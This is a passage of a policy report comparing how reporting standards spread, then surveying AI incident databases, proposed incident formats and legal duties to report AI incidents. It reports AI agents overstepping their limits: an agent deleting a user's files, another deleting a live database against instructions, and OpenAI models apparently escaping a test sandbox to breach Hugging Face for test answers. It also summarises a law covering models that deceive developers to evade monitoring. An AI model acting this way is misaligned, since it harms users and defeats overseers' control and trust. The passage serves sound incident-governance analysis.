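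| Syslog | A line of code | Sees faults on its own machines | Logs in one place, as free text | None | Came with Unix | None |
| Common Event Expression | Rewriting every log message | Little | Events it can compare across products | None | Test versions | Syslog |
| HL7 version 2 | About $10,000 a connection, by its supporters' estimate | Much cheaper connections | Results on the ward, often in the same hospital | Hospitals required it of vendors | Any programming language | Expensive custom links |
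| HL7 version 3 messages | Very high | Little inside a hospital | More consistent data between organisations | Some national programmes | Poor | Version 2 |
| FHIR | Low for a web programmer | Apps for patients, and certification | Data on request | United States, from 2020 | Free specifications and test servers | None for patients' apps, version 2 elsewhere |
| CVE | Minutes a record | Control over how the record describes its product | One name for each flaw | None on most vendors | Scanners | Vendors' own names, which they could keep |
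| CSAF | A new way to publish | Fewer support calls, once customers use it | Automatic matching, given a good inventory | None | Little use without an inventory | Web pages and PDFs |
| Drug reports from companies | About 17 hours a case | Stays on the market | Most of the regulator's data | National laws | Specialist software | Paper, then an older E2B |
| Drug reports from clinicians | About 40 minutes on the American form | Almost nothing | Early signs of rare reactions | None in most countries | A form | None |

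The second table records uptake, with American figures where countries differ.

| Standard | Implemented | Sent | Read by the receiver | Acted on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syslog | Most servers and network equipment | Constantly | Yes, after much guesswork | No count |
| Common Event Expression | A few trial projects | Hardly at all | No count | No count |
| HL7 version 2 | Over 95% of organisations, by HL7's estimate | Routinely, to 78% of exchange networks | 46% of networks must translate laboratory codes | Daily, in treatment |
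| HL7 version 3 messages | Mainly national programmes abroad | In those programmes | In those programmes | No count |
| FHIR | 84% of hospitals in 2019 | 70% of hospitals offered patients access in 2024 | Few counts of requests from apps | No count |
| CVE | Security tools worldwide | About 100,000 records in 2026 | Scanners match them automatically | Federal agencies must repair the flaws in one official catalogue |
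| CSAF | 15 of 460 organisations with advisories | By those 15, some of them very large | 26% of surveyed specialists knew it well | No count |
| Drug reports from companies | 682 companies | About 2.1 million a year | Yes, though for years the FDA left many out of its database | Label changes and further studies |
| Drug reports from clinicians | Open to all | About 6% of reactions in the median study | Yes | The same |

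The last column has few numbers because hardly anyone measures what receivers do with reports. Most claims about which standard "won" are therefore about the first two levels.

### Simple designs

Four of the five pairs fit the claim that simpler standards spread. A program could send a syslog message with one line of code. Common Event Expression was still at version 0.6 after four years of work, when MITRE (2011) announced an architecture with a dictionary, event categories, encodings and profiles. HL7 version 2 and FHIR were both easier to use than version 3, and a CVE record takes less work than a full CSAF advisory.

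Reports of suspected drug side effects contradict the idea that easier standards spread more. British doctors need only four items for a valid report but usually don't send one, while drug companies spend about 17 hours on each case and file in a format full of HL7 version 3 codes.

Another MITRE scheme, similar to CVE, failed. From 2005, the Common Malware Enumeration gave shared identifiers to the most prominent viruses and other malicious programs. Its design was as simple as CVE's, and antivirus companies could keep their own names for the malware. MITRE retired it in 2008, explaining that attackers had moved from worldwide outbreaks to smaller, targeted attacks, so the public had much less need for common names.

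It is also hard to tell a simpler standard from one that does less. A CVE record mainly supplies a name, while a CSAF advisory is meant to let a computer work out which machines need repair. The smallest valid CSAF file is about as short as a CVE record, and much of the difficulty lies in customers' inventories, which simplifying the file would not fix.

Some obstacles to adopting a standard have nothing to do with its design. Thaler and Aboba compare RADIUS and TACACS+, two protocols for checking who may log in to a network. Both met a real need and could spread gradually. TACACS+ had the better design in most respects, but RADIUS won because its specification and code were freely available early on. The standards body for WAP, an early system for bringing web pages to mobile phones, charged $27,000 to join, and two WAP patents required royalties.

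When senders are free to refuse, they favour the standard that takes the least effort to start using, including the effort of getting permission, finding tools and replacing whatever already works. But ease of use does not give anyone a reason to report, which is why a short form hasn't solved under-reporting by doctors.

### Mandates

The drug reaction reports are the best evidence that mandates work. Companies and clinicians report the same kinds of reaction to the same regulator, but companies, which are legally required to report, send about 96% of the reports. The legal duty is not the only difference between the two groups, since companies also employ people to do the reporting and keep records that an inspector can check.

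The other successful standards relied less on compulsion. Syslog and CVE spread without any, although government money paid for CVE throughout. Nextgov/FCW's *MITRE-backed cyber vulnerability program to lose funding Wednesday* (2025) calls CVE the de facto global standard. Hospitals did require HL7 version 2 from their suppliers, but because it was already saving them money. Version 3 had the backing of several governments and did much worse.

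Canada's agency funded only projects that used version 3, hoping that the rest of the market would follow. Ozment and Schechter (2006), in *Bootstrapping the Adoption of Internet Security Protocols*, call a rule that binds only some users a partial mandate. It works if it brings in enough users that the others want to join without being required to. One of their cases is HTTPS, the encrypted form of the web's basic protocol. Visa and Mastercard required online merchants to use it, and the merchants complied. But in 2006 fewer than 300,000 of the necessary certificates existed, compared with 40 million names in .com alone, because sites that took no payments had little reason to adopt it. HTTPS became normal for those sites only after certificates became free and browsers began to warn about unencrypted pages. The toy model required the same combination of lower cost and a penalty when senders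 gained nothing from each other.

Mandates also tend to produce only what they specify. The CVE programme requires its numbering authorities to publish advisories but does not specify a format, so the advisories are nearly always web pages. The EU now requires manufacturers to report exploited flaws through a web form, which does nothing to spread CSAF. Hospitals likewise use standards-based interfaces most for patients' apps, the purpose that American certification rules covered.

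A duty to report works when the receiver can detect and punish failures to report. To spread a particular format, the rule must also name the format, and the receiver must be able to reject reports in any other. The FDA can do all of this with drug companies, but it can't tell when a doctor notices a reaction to a drug and doesn't report it.

### Gains for the sender

The claim that senders adopt standards that benefit them fits more of the record than either of the other claims. Administrators who switched on syslog read the messages themselves. Hospitals paid for connections, so they kept the savings from HL7 version 2. A company that assigns CVE numbers to flaws in its own products controls how the public record describes them. By contrast, Common Event Expression mostly benefits people who analyse logs, CSAF mostly benefits people who run other companies' products, and a doctor who reports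 a drug reaction helps strangers.

Drug companies don't fit the claim that standards spread when reporting benefits the sender, unless avoiding punishment counts as a benefit. If it does, the claim can never fail, because every sender who reports must have had some reason. The claim is more useful if it covers only benefits that senders would get even without a penalty for not reporting. Drug companies are then an exception, as are the doctors and patients who send voluntary reports and get almost nothing in return.

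A standard is also more likely to spread if its first adopters benefit soon. A vendor that publishes in CSAF may eventually get fewer support calls, but only after many customers have installed software that reads the files. Thaler and Aboba point out that when benefits grow only as others join, the first adopters risk losing their investment. CVE numbers, by contrast, were useful to a scanner maker's customers as soon as two products included them.

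The claim that holds up is that, when there is no penalty for ignoring it, a standard spreads if the people who do the work benefit from their own early use of it. Ozment and Schechter give the example of SSH, which lets administrators control distant computers over an encrypted connection. Its commands closely resembled the ones it replaced, and an organisation got nearly the full benefit by switching its own machines, even if no one else switched. Syslog in a machine room and version 2 in a hospital spread in the same way.

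This kind of growth can stop at the edge of the organisation. IPsec, a general scheme for encrypting internet traffic, became common in the private networks that connect staff to their employers. That gave outsiders no reason to adopt it, and it did not come into general use. Version 2 did spread beyond single organisations, but its local codes spread with it.

### Suppliers that choose for everyone

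The three explanations treat each sender as making its own decision. Often a supplier makes it for them.

When American certification rules let health records developers choose any interface, around 32% chose FHIR, according to Digital Health's *Report suggests US health IT approaching FHIR tipping point*. Those developers included Epic, Cerner, MEDITECH and Allscripts, so about 82% of hospitals used their FHIR products. TechTarget's *Market Leaders Drive Certified Health IT FHIR-Enabled API Adoption* puts the hospital figure at 84% by 2019, with market leaders supplying 99% of those installations. This weakens the case that FHIR spread because of its design. The design appealed to a few large firms that had agreed to work together, and their customers got FHIR with the software.

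DNSSEC adds signatures to the internet's address book so that a computer looking up a website can detect a forged address. It isn't a reporting standard, but its adopters face the same problem, because signing does little good until other people's software checks the signatures. Ozment and Schechter expected that a rule for US agencies, public money for free software, and the bundling of DNSSEC with complementary services would together bring widespread adoption among those who stood to benefit, though they could not say how fast.

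Nineteen years later, Misell, Steurer and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Deployment of DNSSEC Bootstrapping Using Authenticated Signals*, scanned 287.6 million domains and found that 5.5% were correctly signed. The forecast was wrong unless very few domain owners stood to benefit. One likely reason for the low uptake is that the subsidy made the software cheaper, but owners who use one company to run a domain and another to register it still had to copy a technical record between the two companies' websites. The bundled services were also a weak incentive, since the ones that authenticate email are useful without DNSSEC.

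Misell and colleagues found DNSSEC signing rates of 45% at the former Google Domains and 44% at the French host OVH, which both switch signing on by default, compared with 0.2% at GoDaddy, the largest operator in the scan. Switzerland pays registrars to deploy DNSSEC, which probably explains why six of the 20 operators that most often publish records for automating the setup are Swiss. Government money seems to have worked better when it went to companies that could act for thousands of customers.

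A supplier's decision gets a standard installed, but installation is only the first level of uptake. In a survey two years after 84% of hospitals had FHIR software, 56% of hospitals said inpatients could reach their records through a FHIR app. Nearly 16% of domains at the website builder Wix had signatures but lacked the entry in the parent zone that allows anyone to rely on them.

### What loose formats and mandates buy

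Loose formats seem to spread quickly but leave receivers with poor data. Syslog, HL7 version 2 and the CVE record all let senders omit most of what a receiver would want, so someone else has to clean up the data. Programmers write parsers for syslog, regional networks translate laboratory codes, and American taxpayers funded the staff who completed CVE records. This work can hide a format's weakness for decades, as it did for CVE until 2026.

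A strict format doesn't guarantee good data. Wunder and colleagues conclude that CSAF could save receivers much of the work of processing advisories, but that only vendors can make the advisories complete. Drug companies' reports often lack the patient's age, despite decades of compulsory filing and an elaborate format.

OSV is the main exception to the trade-off. Its records are precise and still spread quickly, because the package registries had already settled the product names. FHIR may turn out to be another, since national profiles can tighten its loose core rules after programmers have the basic software working.

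Mandates can set deadlines, which voluntary schemes do not. For example, companies must report serious unexpected drug reactions within 15 days. The usual criticism that mandates secure filing without speed or quality is still half right about speed, since changing the format of those reports took almost 14 years in the United States. Deadlines also usually run from when the sender becomes aware of the event, which the receiver can seldom check.

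Mandates can also inflate the numbers, as the drug companies' help lines probably have.

The criticism of loose formats holds up better on data quality, but some of the poor data blamed on them arises because voluntary schemes have to accept almost anything. A receiver with legal power can reject a faulty report and expect another, and the FDA now checks the names of American products against their official labels. A regulator that sent back a doctor's incomplete voluntary report would probably never see it again.

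### How much nine cases can show

The pairs are few and they overlap. Version 3 appears in two of them and also underlies the new drug-report format, and MITRE ran both CVE and Common Event Expression. Most of the cases are also big successes or expensive failures, which people are more likely to remember. The entries for effort and gain are judgements, and people who know which standard won will tend to judge it easy and useful.

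Guérin (2018), in *Network Technology Adoption*, reports that about 60% of 200 randomly chosen internet standards came into wide use among their intended users, so success is more common than a list of famous failures suggests. In the same research, incumbents and incompatibility lowered a standard's chances, as they did for version 3. However, McQuistin and colleagues found that RFCs that replaced earlier ones were more likely than others to be deployed, probably because people mostly revise protocols that are already in use. The slow progress of the 2009 syslog standard looks unusual by comparison.

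Statistical models only partly explain why some standards are deployed and others are not. Given one deployed RFC and one that was not, a model based on the features in earlier research identifies the deployed one about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. McQuistin and colleagues raised this to 84% by adding features, on a smaller set of 155 RFCs. However, one added feature was how often other RFCs cited the document in its first year, which may be an early sign of success as much as a cause.

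Observers can also judge a standard a failure too soon. IPv6 gives the internet far more addresses than the older IPv4 but is incompatible with it. It became a proposed standard in 1995, and hardly anyone used it until about 2009. Guérin's model gave it a 1.5% chance of success. Yet by 2018 about 28% of the thousand most popular websites supported it, because IPv4 addresses had run out and begun to cost real money. Anyone who waited the ten years that Thaler and Aboba suggest would have called IPv6 a failure in 2005. CSAF could follow a similar course, since the need for it may grow with the number of flaws.

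The hardest problem is that several causes act at once, and sometimes a standard's spread leads to a mandate rather than the other way round. FHIR's simpler design, its good timing and the coming American law all helped it at the same time. Regulators also often mandate standards that are already spreading. ONC's *The Heat is On* describes a 2020 rule that made FHIR Release 4 compulsory after most hospitals had FHIR software, although the developers counted in the earlier analysis had used Release 2 and still had to upgrade. The US government likewise built its catalogue of exploited flaws on CVE numbers, which were already in general use. In such cases, some of the mandate's apparent success is due to whatever made the standard popular enough to choose.

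Regulators have sometimes required a standard before it was widely used, which makes the effect of compulsion alone easier to see. England and parts of Canada adopted version 3 before it had a large market, and got expensive systems that did not work well together. Drug regulators imposed E2B(R3) on companies that already had a working format, and those companies are slowly moving to it. The regulators were the only recipients of those reports, whereas a Canadian hospital could keep using version 2 for nearly everything it did.

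## Public AI incident databases and proposed common formats

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or, in broader definitions, nearly did. *A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) points out that most countries have neither a legal duty to report such events nor a standard way to classify them. Several public databases record them anyway, mostly by collecting news coverage. The company that built or used the system seldom submits a report, so the people who run the databases also have to prepare the reports.

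### Where the records come from

Sean McGregor began work on the AI Incident Database in 2018, because companies kept repeating each other's mistakes and had no shared record of them. Anyone can submit a report, usually a news article. An editor decides whether to accept it and which incident it belongs to, so one incident can have many reports. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (Russo, Orlando and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a warehouse robot that punctured a can of bear repellent. According to the incident's summary, 24 Amazon workers went to hospital, but according to one linked article, 54 workers needed treatment, besides one in critical condition. The database keeps the articles, so readers can see the disagreement.

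An incident's record also names the organisations involved and the people affected, and describes the system's purpose. The database held over 5,000 reports in January 2026, and its newest incident in mid-November was number 1828. These figures show roughly how much the database has recorded, but not how often AI causes harm. At least 15 of the 148 incidents added between May and July concern Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people. Atherton (2026) explains in *AI Incident Roundup* that he had noticed reports of manipulated election videos there and searched back through the local press.

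The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, automated the whole process. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those that cover the same event. Software then summarises each event and fills in fields such as the industry, the type of harm, the people affected and the AI system's task.

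In November 2026 the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 18,935 entries, ten times as many as the AI Incident Database. Many are hazards, events that could plausibly lead to harm but have not, so the total is far higher than the number of harms recorded. The entries for 10 November include Microsoft's lobbying against a ban on Chinese parts for data centres, and a forecast that Germany could lose 800,000 jobs to AI over 15 years.

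Editors compile the AIAAIC repository by hand from public sources, and members of the public can submit cases. The name stands for "AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies", and the repository includes disputes and older kinds of automation as well as AI incidents. Its fields cover the system, its governance, the sector, the risk and the harm. MIT's AI Incident Tracker classifies records from the AI Incident Database by cause, type of risk and severity. It collects no events of its own, so it has the same gaps in coverage.

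### One incident in two databases

In November 2026 the OECD's monitor picked up a story about a University of Chicago law professor who had given Claude, Anthropic's AI model, a routine editing task. Claude deleted his syllabus and a year's worth of lecture notes, though he later recovered the files. The left column below gives the OECD's entry. The right column illustrates how the AI Incident Database would probably record the same event, judging by its other entries.

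| | OECD monitor | AI Incident Database |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes it | Software, from news articles | Someone submits an article and an editor approves it |
| Title | "Claude AI Accidentally Deletes Law Professor's Lecture Notes and Syllabus" | "Claude Reportedly Deleted Law Professor's Lecture Notes During Editing Task" |
| Parties | "Consumers" | Anthropic and the professor |
| Harm | "Economic/Property" | Blank until somebody applies a set of labels |
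| Autonomy | Low, with a person in the loop | Blank until somebody applies a set of labels |
| Grounds for including it | A generated paragraph of reasoning | The articles themselves |

The OECD's fixed categories let a researcher count all the property losses in seconds, but the researcher has to trust labels assigned by software. In the AI Incident Database, a researcher can check the account of an incident but has to label the cases before counting them.

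Neither record would help an engineer much. To work out why Claude deleted the files, they would need the professor's instructions, the commands Claude ran and any reasoning it wrote down. Anthropic and the professor may have this material, but journalists normally don't. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan note in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) that voluntary databases rely on public information and so usually lack it.

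### Which events count

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) found that, as of July 2025, there was no consensus on what counted as an AI incident. The OECD counts an event only if an AI system directly or indirectly led to harm to people's health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. It calls an event a hazard if harm is merely plausible. The AI Incident Database also accepts "near harm", and AIAAIC's definition covers events that could cause harm. Statutory definitions are mostly narrower than any of these.

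The professor got his files back, so it is debatable whether he suffered harm. The OECD's software classified the case as harm because the files had been deleted. An editor at the AI Incident Database wouldn't have to decide, because the database also accepts near misses.

Database editors also have to decide where one incident ends and the next begins. Last spring the AI Incident Database listed two Florida scams separately. In both, criminals sent the owners of a missing dog an AI-generated picture of it and asked for money for the vet. The database listed a Taiwanese romance scam that allegedly used voice-changing software to defraud more than 20,000 people as one incident. Both choices are reasonable, because the dog cases reached the press separately and the Taiwanese prosecutors brought one case. But as a result, readers can learn almost nothing about the number of victims from a count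 of incidents.

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists these questions among many that remain unsettled. It also compares the taxonomies, or sets of categories, used to sort incidents. Some, such as one from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), classify the harm, in CSET's case as tangible or intangible. Others classify the cause. The "Goals, Methods, and Failures" (GMF) taxonomy records what the system was for, what technology it used and what went wrong, and marks each label as "known" or "potential".

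The AI Incident Database hosts several taxonomies, including these two and MIT's, but nobody has applied any of them to all its records. The main obstacle seems to be labour. *Matching Incidents to Use Cases* (Kornilova, McGregor and Atherton, 2026) describes labelling systems' goals by hand as slow and speculative, and the database is a small non-profit. Software can label records in bulk. One tool described on the database's blog uses a language model and stores a short reason for each choice, but it misclassifies some incidents.

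Taxonomies also become outdated. Sidhu and colleagues point out that a taxonomy that sorted systems by technology and predated the transformer, the design behind today's language models, would now put most new incidents under "other".

### Three proposed formats

The OECD's *Towards a Common Reporting Framework for AI Incidents*, published in February 2025, sets out 29 criteria for reporting incidents. OECD staff narrowed these down from 88 candidates, drawn partly from the AI Incident Database and the OECD's own portal on product recalls. Seven are mandatory, including a description of the incident. The optional ones include much of what an investigator would want, such as how far the system acted on its own and whether it caused the harm directly or only contributed. The framework leaves countries some flexibility in how they use it.

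The template from Sidhu and colleagues is more detailed. Asterisks mark 17 fields, apparently as required, and one of these, the submission date, is filled in automatically. The reporter must give a name, an affiliation, three dates (when the incident began, when it was detected and when the system returned to normal), the model's name and version, its intended use, who was affected and how, and the suspected causes. The first report can be rough. The receiver gives it a number, and reporters can add detail in later reports with the same number.

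The professor can tick "unknown" on the template for any of the dates, but not for the model's version, which people who use the model through an app may never see. It also isn't obvious when a single mistaken deletion would "end". These problems are easy to fix, and the template improves on the European Commission's forms, which ask for an end date without defining it. The box for describing what the system did has no asterisk, perhaps by oversight, although the OECD requires a description.

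The third format covers only AI agents, systems that act through tools such as a web browser or a command line. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, searched 17 kinds of source, including security advisories, court records and the existing incident databases. They found 602 candidates, merged 115 duplicates, and kept 487 records. Every record needs a working link and a word-for-word quotation that supports it. The other required fields describe:

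- whether the agent acted, was the target, or only produced something a person acted on
- how the event became public, for instance through a real attack, a researcher's demonstration, or a failure that no attacker triggered
- whether a real party suffered a consequence
- how much the agent did without approval
- which kind of system it was, what set off the event, and which safeguards were in place.

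Where the sources don't give an answer, the curators must mark the field as unknown. One of their examples is an agent from the coding company Replit that reportedly deleted a live database in July 2025, although the user had repeatedly told it to change nothing. They recorded this as a failure with real harm and no attacker, and classed the agent as "semi-autonomous" because it ran several commands without asking about each one. If Claude deleted the professor's files in the same way, the registry's curators would presumably call it semi-autonomous too, but the OECD's software gave it the lowest level of autonomy at which a system acts at all. Both databases have a field for autonomy, but merging them would produce contradictory answers.

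Requiring the field about harm was clearly worthwhile. Of the 202 records of real attacks or failures without an attacker, 179 involved real harm, compared with only five of the 285 records of researchers' demonstrations or reported vulnerabilities. A catalogue that called all 487 "incidents" would mix events that usually caused harm with findings that rarely did.

Requiring a field doesn't help if no public source has the information. The registry has a field for the agent's access to tools, but it is unknown in all 487 records. In 390 of them, the sources don't show whether the safeguards worked. The curators' employer sells security products for agents, a conflict of interest that they disclose. The second reviewer could see the first one's labels while checking them.

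### Who files reports

No developer, deployer or regulator seems to file reports in any of these formats. This means little for the template, which dates from 2026, but much more for the AI Incident Database. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) writes that he always expected companies and governments to collect and share incidents, and that after eight years this has not happened as he hoped.

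McGregor thinks companies don't report incidents because they fear lawsuits, the same fear that discouraged American hospitals from reporting their errors. He thinks governments hold back because collecting incident data would be politically difficult, since it could increase the liabilities of powerful companies. He advises companies to record incidents internally and have their lawyers turn them into engineering requirements, which would make products safer without adding anything to a public database.

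Sidhu and colleagues read the published safety policies of 11 AI developers and found that six explicitly describe a channel for reporting problems. Reports sent through these channels go to the developer, which decides what to do with them and whether to tell anyone.

Organisations affected by an incident are sometimes more open about it. In November 2026 the research group Epoch AI described how AI agents run by a safety-testing firm had tried to exploit its website. The Japanese city of Toyooka announced that its self-driving bus had hit a stone wall. Both accounts became entries in the AI Incident Database, but they were ordinary web pages in the organisations' own words. Regulators have mostly used their own formats too. The European Commission, for example, wrote separate templates for the reports it requires.

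The OECD's framework has had more influence on other standards than on reports. According to McGregor, it prompted the standards bodies ETSI and ISO to start work on AI incidents.

The databases have gained readers much faster than contributors. *Funding the AIID* (McGregor, 2026) reports over 400,000 active users in 2025, although McGregor was appealing for donations at the time. Trustible, a company that sponsors the database, matches past incidents to its customers' planned uses of AI. The registry's curators compared their records with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 tests for agents, and found that every test involved an attacker. The registry has 92 failures with no attacker, so a developer who relied on those tests would miss a common way for agents to go wrong. With health records, by contrast, far more hospitals sent data than routinely used it.

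### One format or several sets of categories

A shared format would let people combine records from different countries and notice small harms that add up, much as drug regulators see patterns across many hospitals' reports. Sidhu and colleagues note that this kind of analysis requires common categories and a common reporting system. Companies that operate in many countries would also need to learn only one form.

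The argument for several sets of categories is that people want different information from the same record. A security team wants to know how an attacker got in, and a labour inspector wants to know who lost their job. McGregor, who has worked on this question for the OECD, thinks that forcing security methods onto other incidents slows adoption, as does forcing other methods onto security incidents.

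Kornilova and colleagues explain why the CVE model fits many AI incidents badly. A software flaw exists whether or not anybody exploits it, so it can have a number and a list of affected versions. A hiring model that has learned to prefer men may be working as its training data would suggest, and it does harm only when an employer uses it to choose staff. Listing incidents by model would show an employer many irrelevant cases about the same model and hide relevant ones about a different model used for the same purpose. Trustible therefore compares intended uses instead of product names.

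Sidhu and colleagues conclude that definitions eventually need to agree, because they determine who must report, but that several taxonomies can coexist. This seems right as long as the taxonomies apply to the same records. MIT's labels work alongside CSET's because both use the AI Incident Database's incident numbers. The OECD's monitor builds its entries separately from news articles, so researchers have to compare the stories to find out whether an entry is also in the AI Incident Database.

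That suggests agreeing on less than a full format at first. If the databases shared only a common number for each event, a date, a short description and a note of whether anyone was harmed, each could keep its own categories. CVE spread among scanner makers in much the same way, because they only had to add one column to their existing databases. But someone would have to decide whether two stories describe the same event. The registry's curator had to review every proposed match by hand to remove 115 duplicates.

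## Legal duties to report AI incidents

The public databases depend on journalists because AI companies rarely file reports. A few governments now require companies to report some incidents. By July 2025, only China and the EU had made such reports compulsory for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*. California, New York and Illinois have since passed their own laws.

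| Law | Who reports | To whom | What triggers a report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | National authority for product safety | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights | 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for infrastructure or a widespread breach |
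| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | The European Commission's AI Office | A serious incident | "Without undue delay" |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of the most powerful models | The state's Office of Emergency Services | Four kinds of "critical safety incident" | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | Developers of the most powerful models | The state | The same four kinds | 72 hours |

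### High-risk systems in Europe

The AI Act classifies a system as high-risk if it does a sensitive task, such as ranking job applicants or assessing loans, or is a safety component of a regulated product. The provider is the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name.

Suppose an employer tells Exampleware, the maker of its hiring tool, on 4 March 2028 that the tool has been marking down every applicant with a career break, most of them mothers. This may breach equality law, which would make it a serious incident. Exampleware must report it as soon as it establishes that the tool probably caused the problem, and by 19 March at the latest. The deadline would be 14 March if the tool had contributed to a death, and 6 March if it had disrupted a power grid. Exampleware may send an incomplete report first and finish it later.

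The European Commission's draft guidance covers harm that an AI system causes indirectly. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents* explains that a wrong medical analysis counts even if the harm comes only after a doctor has acted on it. Otherwise, providers could easily avoid reporting, since a person nearly always makes some decision between an AI system's output and an injury.

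Article 73 also gives duties to those who receive reports. The authority must take appropriate measures within seven days and notify the Commission of every serious incident immediately. Exampleware must investigate, and it must tell the authority before altering the tool in a way that could hide the cause. Most older reporting standards have no rule about what the receiver does after getting a report.

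### A form with batch numbers

The European Commission published a draft form for reporting AI incidents in September 2025. The accompanying notice, the Commission's *AI Act* (2025), invited comments until 7 November and stated that the EU was seeking to align with the OECD's common framework.

The European Commission's form, *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)*, has five sections: administrative details, the AI system, the incident, the provider's analysis, and general comments. Much of it would suit Exampleware's hiring tool, including the list of harms to tick, the reference number that links later reports to the first one, and the space to describe what went wrong, the effects and the likely cause.

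Other fields seem to have been written for a different industry. One is labelled "Manufacturer awareness date of reportability", although the AI Act calls the company a provider. Others are for a serial number, a lot or batch number, a firmware version and a "Nomenclature text". A hiring tool that runs on a web server has no batch number. The wording almost certainly comes from the EU's incident form for medical devices, which have manufacturers, batches and an official nomenclature. But makers of AI medical devices will rarely need this form, because Article 73 requires them to report only breaches of fundamental rights, as other rules already cover injuries.

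The borrowed wording could affect the data. The form has a field for the estimated number of users affected, but the users of a hiring tool are employers. If one employer used it to reject 400 women unfairly, the correct answer might be 1. The "Model" field is beside the catalogue number, so it seems to mean the product's model, and there is no field for the general-purpose AI model the product is built on. If ten products failed because of the same underlying model, an authority would have to notice that in the free text. The form also has no fields for the instructions the system received or for its logs.

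The form has fields for when the provider detected the incident and when it realised that it had to report. The deadlines in Article 73 run from the day the provider becomes aware of the incident, so an authority could use the two dates to find a provider that spent six weeks deciding whether the rules applied. However, the field for "date and time of detection" has room only for a date, which is imprecise when the shortest deadline is two days.

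### Whether the high-risk duty has started

The EU AI Act's *Article 73* was due to apply from 2 August 2026, and the online copy still gives that date. A 2026 amending regulation postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 for sensitive uses such as hiring, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

The effect of this on incident reports is less clear, because Article 73 is in a separate chapter from the requirements for high-risk systems. An authority could read the law strictly and argue that the reporting duty already applies. But the duty binds only providers of high-risk systems, so it probably has no practical effect while the rules for those systems are on hold. If so, Europe will get its first compulsory reports about hiring tools and loan software in December 2027 at the earliest. The delay also gives the Commission time to remove the batch numbers.

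### The largest general-purpose models

Article 55 of the EU AI Act is already in force. It requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable models from the largest developers, to document and report serious incidents and possible corrective measures. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* describes the Commission's separate template for these reports, published in November 2025, and notes that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

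The Act sets no fixed deadline, but the EU's code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply, sets several. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* gives them as five days for a cybersecurity breach and 15 days for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also fine them for supplying incomplete information, which could include a vague report.

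### California's four kinds of incident

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. A developer must report a critical safety incident, which means one of four things:

- Somebody gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), alters them or steals them, and death or injury results.
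- A catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results.
- A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) describes the three kinds of incident that involve harm, and Arnold and Llerena's *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026) discusses the one about deception. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. According to the California Assembly's analysis of the bill, a fall in share value doesn't count towards the $1 billion.

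The developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. A missed report can bring a civil penalty of up to $1 million.

The report needs only four items, which the legal publisher Counsel Stack reproduces from the statute. A complete one could look like this:

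```
Date:          9 March 2027
Why it counts: Loss of control of a frontier model, causing bodily injury
Statement:     An agent we were testing on factory software restarted a machine.
               One worker broke a wrist.
Internal use:  Yes
```

Anyone, including employees and members of the public, can report an AI incident through the portal linked from Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. The largest developers must also use the portal to send summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months.

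Outsiders will see little of these reports, which are exempt from public-records requests, according to CalMatters (2025). In 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services will start publishing a report on the incidents it is notified of, and companies can have trade secrets removed from what the governor and the Legislature see. California has published no count so far, and a total of zero in 2027 might only mean that incidents went unreported.

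### New York, Illinois and Washington

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define a critical safety incident exactly as California does, so a company operating in all three states needs only one definition. New York's deadline is much shorter than California's. Foxxe Labs' *New York's AI Safety Reporting Law Sets Benchmark* gives it as 72 hours and argues that companies will face a more demanding duty there than in Europe. New York's deadline is stricter for most incidents, but Europe allows only two days to report disruption to infrastructure. Europe's definition also covers far more, including a single serious injury caused by an AI system that was working as its developer intended.

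Arnold and Llerena point out that some state laws limit how far officials can share what companies tell them about models they use internally. They single out Illinois, where the information could stay in an agency that has little authority to act on it.

The federal government has no equivalent scheme. In *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the California governor's office describes the federal approach as mainly voluntary, though the office is a political opponent of the current federal administration. SB 53 lets the state accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule if one is adopted.

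### The Hugging Face breach

The first serious test of these laws came in July 2026. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, and had switched off some of their safety filters and confined them to an environment with no internet access. The models got out and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models and data, apparently to get the answers to the test. Nobody seems to have told them to do this. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had detected a breach, and OpenAI said five days later that its models were responsible.

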